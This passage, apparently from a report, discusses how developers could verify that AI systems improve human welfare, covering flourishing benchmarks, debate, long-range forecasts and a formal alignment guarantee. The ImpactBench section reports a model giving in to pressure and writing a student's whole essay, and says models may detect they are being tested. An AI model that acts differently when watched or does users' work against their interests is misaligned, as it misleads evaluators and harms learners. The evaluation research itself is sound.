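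A system that passed would have learned something about which lives tend to go well, but not necessarily what makes them go well. In the Global Flourishing Study, people who were married, retired or attended religious services more than once a week reported higher well-being on average. A system could use these correlations to make good predictions, but it would still be a mistake to advise the student to retire. A system that predicts welfare accurately can also give bad advice if training rewarded it for something other than welfare.

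Another check is whether different measures of welfare agree. The developer could compare students' questionnaires with reports from their friends. If each measure has a correlation of 0.7 with how the students' lives are really going, and their errors are unrelated, the two should have a correlation of about 0.49. A correlation of 0.8 might only mean that students tell their friends the same story they put on the questionnaire, so it would not necessarily make the measures more trustworthy. If an assistant has taught students to expect less of themselves, both measures could improve while the students' writing gets worse.

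Agreement between measures is stronger evidence when they could easily have disagreed, as a student's mood diary and unaided writing test could. When they disagree, one of them may be faulty, or they may reflect different theories of welfare. A hedonist and an objective-list theorist could accept both results and still disagree about whether the student was better off.

Past moral change is the nearest thing to a known answer for values on reflection. A developer could train a system only on text from before the abolition of slavery, give it the testimony of enslaved people, and see whether it came to oppose slavery. If it didn't, that would be strong evidence against its way of learning values. Success would be harder to interpret, partly because modern ideas can leak into a model of the past, as ProgressGym's historical models show. There are also few cases to test, so a system could succeed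 by luck. If it flipped a coin for each of five moral changes, it would get all five right about 3% of the time. And people choose the cases because they already agree about them, so a perfect score wouldn't show that the system was right about a question that still divides people.

### Benchmarks of human flourishing

Benchmarks, standard sets of tests for comparing AI systems, produce results in hours. Hilliard and colleagues built one with 1,229 questions about seven areas of life, including health, relationships and faith. About 70% of the questions have a fixed correct answer, and many come from existing tests of subjects such as anatomy, philosophy and personal finance. Language models wrote most of the open-ended questions, but people wrote those about faith. Language models also graded the open-ended answers and were told to judge as experts in each area would.

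The overall score is a geometric mean, which multiplies the seven area scores and takes the seventh root, so one low score pulls the total down a lot. OpenAI's o3 had the highest total, 72 out of 100, but scored only 43 on faith. Leaving out faith would raise its total to about 78. Most of the seven areas come from the work of Tyler VanderWeele, who directs Harvard's Human Flourishing Program. He treats religious community as a pathway to flourishing rather than a main component of it. Hilliard and colleagues added faith partly because of research linking it to flourishing. Whether o3 should lose those six points depends on what a good life contains, which testing AI models can't settle.

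Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, test how models behave in conversation. They gathered material from 26 benchmarks, some of which experts had submitted, and turned it into 809 descriptions of good or bad behaviour. The process relies heavily on language models:

1. Claude Opus 5 drafted the descriptions, and the team's own experts revised them.
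2. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote scenarios designed to bring out each behaviour.
3. Claude Sonnet 5 played a teenage or adult user, and talked to each of ten models for up to six turns.
4. GPT-5.6 Luna read each conversation and judged whether the behaviour had occurred.

In 48,540 conversations, the models showed the desired behaviour 68.7% of the time and avoided the harmful behaviour 53.1% of the time. They did worst on learning and skills, where the figures were 45.9% and 16.3%. In one conversation, a simulated student with a deadline asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis and an outline. The model first asked for the student's ideas, but after some pressure it wrote the whole essay. It later followed one rule of academic honesty by refusing to invent citations, but it had already done the student's thinking for them.

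This is a useful warning about how models respond to pressure, but it doesn't show how often they give in during ordinary use, because the scenarios were designed to make them fail. The models may also have detected that they were being tested. Luna judged the conversations while also being one of the ten models under test, and it came second. This doesn't prove that the judge was biased, but it makes human checks more important. When Luna judged the same 240 conversations three times, it gave the same verdict every time in 82.5% of them. It agreed with the majority of outside experts in 83.3% of the cases compared, with a kappa of 0.67. However, several experts had rated the same conversations for only four of the 809 behaviours. All ten models failed every test for one group of harmful behaviours, which involved intruding on users' planning. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say that the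 scoring should be re-examined before anyone attributes these failures to the models.

Neither benchmark measures what happens to people afterwards. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say that passing a test of support for users' agency doesn't show that users become more independent or learn better. Hilliard and colleagues score only models' answers. To test whether scores predict outcomes, researchers could randomly assign people to the ten models and compare their welfare a year later. But with only ten models, the correlation between benchmark scores and average outcomes would have to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Until someone does such a study, a high score is evidence of approved behaviour in simulated conversations.

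### Experts and debates

Experts can consider consequences that a student's rating doesn't reflect. For example, a writing teacher may know that students who receive an outline rarely learn to make one. But the experts who reviewed ImpactBench often disagreed. On the four behaviours that several of them rated, pairs of experts gave the same verdict between 44% and 73% of the time. They agreed least about whether a model gave learners enough support to do the work themselves, which is the judgment needed in the outline example.

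If a panel of teachers approves of an assistant, the assistant probably meets the standards of their profession. Their approval doesn't show that students benefit, but researchers can compare the teachers' predictions with what happens to the students. They can't check judgements about values this way. A moral philosopher may know the arguments better than other people, but no later result can show that the philosopher's conclusion was right.

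Debate is a way to help people judge questions too hard for them to answer alone. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, each trying to expose mistakes in the other's case, and a person decides who won. Suppose one claims that students who use AI outlines write just as well a year later, and cites a study. The other can point out that the study measured essays written with AI help. The judge then has to check only that detail instead of reading all the research.

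Debate works best when a disagreement comes down to something the judge can check. But the debaters might agree on every fact about the student and still disagree about whether a year of better writing is worth ten miserable evenings. An answer that survives the debate has faced an opponent with a reason to attack it, though it could still be wrong if both systems overlooked the same thing or if one was more persuasive. If the developer trains the systems on the verdicts, debate becomes part of the training signal, and the developer again needs a separate check.

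### How well people forecast decades ahead

Experts, debates and simulated outcomes often depend on predictions about the distant future, and there is little evidence about how accurate such predictions are. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a review by Luke Muehlhauser, explains that many old forecasts are too vague to score. Others are precise but hard to check, for example because nobody reliably measures the relevant quantity any more. A 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000 is easy to score, and was slightly too high. A prediction that an assistant will leave students "better off" is too vague, so a developer could instead predict the students' average score on a particular writing test, taken without help on a particular date.

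Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored some unusually long forecasts in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*. People had made these forecasts in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. They gave the probability that various countries would openly become nuclear powers and, in 1997, also the probability that various borders would change.

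The researchers used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives a 20% chance to an event that happens gets (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64.

| Subject | Experts' average score | Non-experts' average score | Increase in error per year ahead |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.002 |
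| Border changes | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.005 |

Experts on nuclear weapons were clearly better forecasters than non-experts. When they gave a country more than a 50% chance of becoming a nuclear power, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-experts. Experts on borders had no such advantage, but both they and the non-experts beat a rule that always predicted the actual frequency of border changes, which nobody could have known in 1997.

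Tetlock and colleagues warn against drawing broad conclusions. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. The researchers also chose subjects that change slowly to give the forecasters a fair chance. How a new technology will change people's values is probably harder to predict than where a border will be. A developer who relies on an expert's forecast of such changes therefore needs evidence that the expert is good at predicting them.

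Forecasts of rare disasters are even harder to check, because a forecaster can score well by dismissing a risk that happens not to materialise. In 1997, nuclear experts gave an average chance of 11% to nuclear war within 25 years, while non-experts gave 18%. There was no war, so the experts scored better. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that if a nuclear war had broken out by 2007, the experts would have scored worse. The experts also put the chance of nuclear war within 100 years at 40%, and the non-experts put it at 42%. Nobody can finish scoring those forecasts until 2097. Checking a system that advises on the welfare of future generations would involve the same delay, and its most important predictions might be about events that happen at most once.

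### A mathematical guarantee

Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, ask whether anyone could verify an AI system before it acts. They imagine one that sets policies such as tax rates. Each person has a utility for every possible state of society, and a formula such as the average combines these utilities into social welfare. They call a policy "probably approximately aligned" if, with probability at least 1 − δ, its expected total welfare, discounted by the factor γ as before, is within ε of the best possible.

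They prove that such a policy exists if the system has a good enough world model. The policy uses the world model to simulate the results of each action, asks a random sample of people how satisfied they would be in each simulated future, and picks the action with the highest estimated total. The world model's error, measured by the KL divergence between the true probabilities and the predicted ones, must be below

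ε²(1 − γ)⁶ / (8ΔU²)

for every situation and every action, where ΔU is the range of possible utilities. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1 and γ is 0.9, so that total welfare can't exceed 10. To come within 1 point of the best total, the error must be below 0.000000125. If an event really has a 50% chance of happening, the world model has to predict that chance to within about 0.025 percentage points. With γ at 0.99 and the same relative tolerance, it has to be within about 0.00025 points.

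Berdoz and Wattenhofer accept that predictive models are unlikely to be this accurate in most realistic settings. They also note that measuring the error exactly requires knowing the true probabilities. A developer who used their proof would therefore still need to check the world model separately.

The guarantee also assumes that the members of society and their utilities never change. If utilities did change, people's answers today wouldn't show how satisfied they would be with the same state of society later, and an AI government would probably change what people want. Berdoz and Wattenhofer acknowledge that people's preferences may change, and say it isn't clear how to include this in their analysis. Because the members are fixed, the guarantee doesn't cover future generations. Even if every assumption held, it would cover only the utilities people report, which may not match their later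 welfare.

### If every check is another proxy

The writing test is only a proxy for the student's welfare. A developer could check it by asking former students how their lives turned out, but their answers are also a proxy, and so is anything the developer might use to check those answers. It can seem that checking never gets closer to the student's welfare itself.

Imperfect checks on an AI system can expose errors if they don't all fail in the same way. Nobody had a perfect thermometer to compare the first ones with, but people could compare instruments that worked in different ways and investigate when the readings differed.

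Suppose a good assistant has a 90% chance of passing each of three checks and a harmful one has a 40% chance. If the checks make unrelated errors, the harmful assistant passes all three only 6.4% of the time, and the good one about 73% of the time. A developer who first thought the two equally likely could then be about 92% confident that an assistant that passed all three is good. If the checks always make the same errors, the second and third add nothing, and the developer should be only about 69% confident. To find out how much the checks' errors overlap, the developer can build some bad assistants, such as one that flatters students and writes every essay for them, and see which checks catch each one.

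Checks become less reliable when a developer uses them repeatedly to choose between versions. If the developer tests 50 harmful versions, there is a 96% chance that at least one will pass all three checks, even if the checks' errors are unrelated. Keeping whichever version passes is a form of optimisation against the checks, so the developer should hold one check back and use it only on the final candidate.

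This reply to the objection works well for later welfare, because skills tests, health records and friends' reports can go wrong in different ways. It is weaker for values on reflection, because surveys, expert panels and debate judges all depend on people living now, and every check could miss a prejudice those people share. For the welfare of people in 2150, nobody has a direct measurement to compare the others with.

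### Acting without a check

When nobody can check a system's view of what matters, people can still limit the damage if it is wrong. One way is to prefer decisions that they can reverse. Suppose a planning system is 80% confident that later generations will want a large dam, and the alternative is a smaller scheme that people could remove. The table gives the value of each:

| | System is right about later values | System is wrong | Expected value at 80% confidence |
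|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Large dam | 10 | −30 | 2.0 |
| Removable scheme | 6 | −2 | 4.4 |

The removable scheme is better unless the system is more than 87.5% likely to be right. The planners don't need an exact probability, as long as they are sure it is below 87.5%.

Berdoz and Wattenhofer propose something similar for governments. They call a policy "safe" if, with high probability, every action it might take leaves society in a state from which the best possible policy could still achieve some minimum level of welfare. Any AI system could propose actions, and their method would block any it couldn't verify as safe. Verifying that an action is safe is less demanding than finding the best one, but it also depends on the world model. With utilities from 0 to 1 and γ at 0.9, a world model that misjudged the probability of a single 50–50 event by five percentage points would lead the method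 to block every action. Doing nothing can also have irreversible effects, for example if a government delays flood defences until after a flood.

A system can also leave decisions to the people they affect. The student knows things about their evening that no benchmark contains, and can complain if the assistant chooses badly. Deference is less reliable if the assistant has already changed what the student wants, and it can't protect people who don't exist yet, because living people could all agree on a plan that harms their descendants.

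Finally, a system can state its uncertainty about values. It could weight each moral theory by how plausible it seems and choose the action with the best weighted average result. But the theories don't share a common scale, and one that counts trillions of possible future lives could outweigh all the others even with a tiny weight. It is often more useful to show where the decision changes. If flood defences cost $100 million now and would prevent a $1 billion loss in 100 years, they are worth building at any discount rate below about 2.3%. That makes them worth building at Stern's rate of 1.4% but not at Nordhaus's rate of 5.5%, so the system can show the government that its decision depends on the discount rate and leave the choice of rate to the government.
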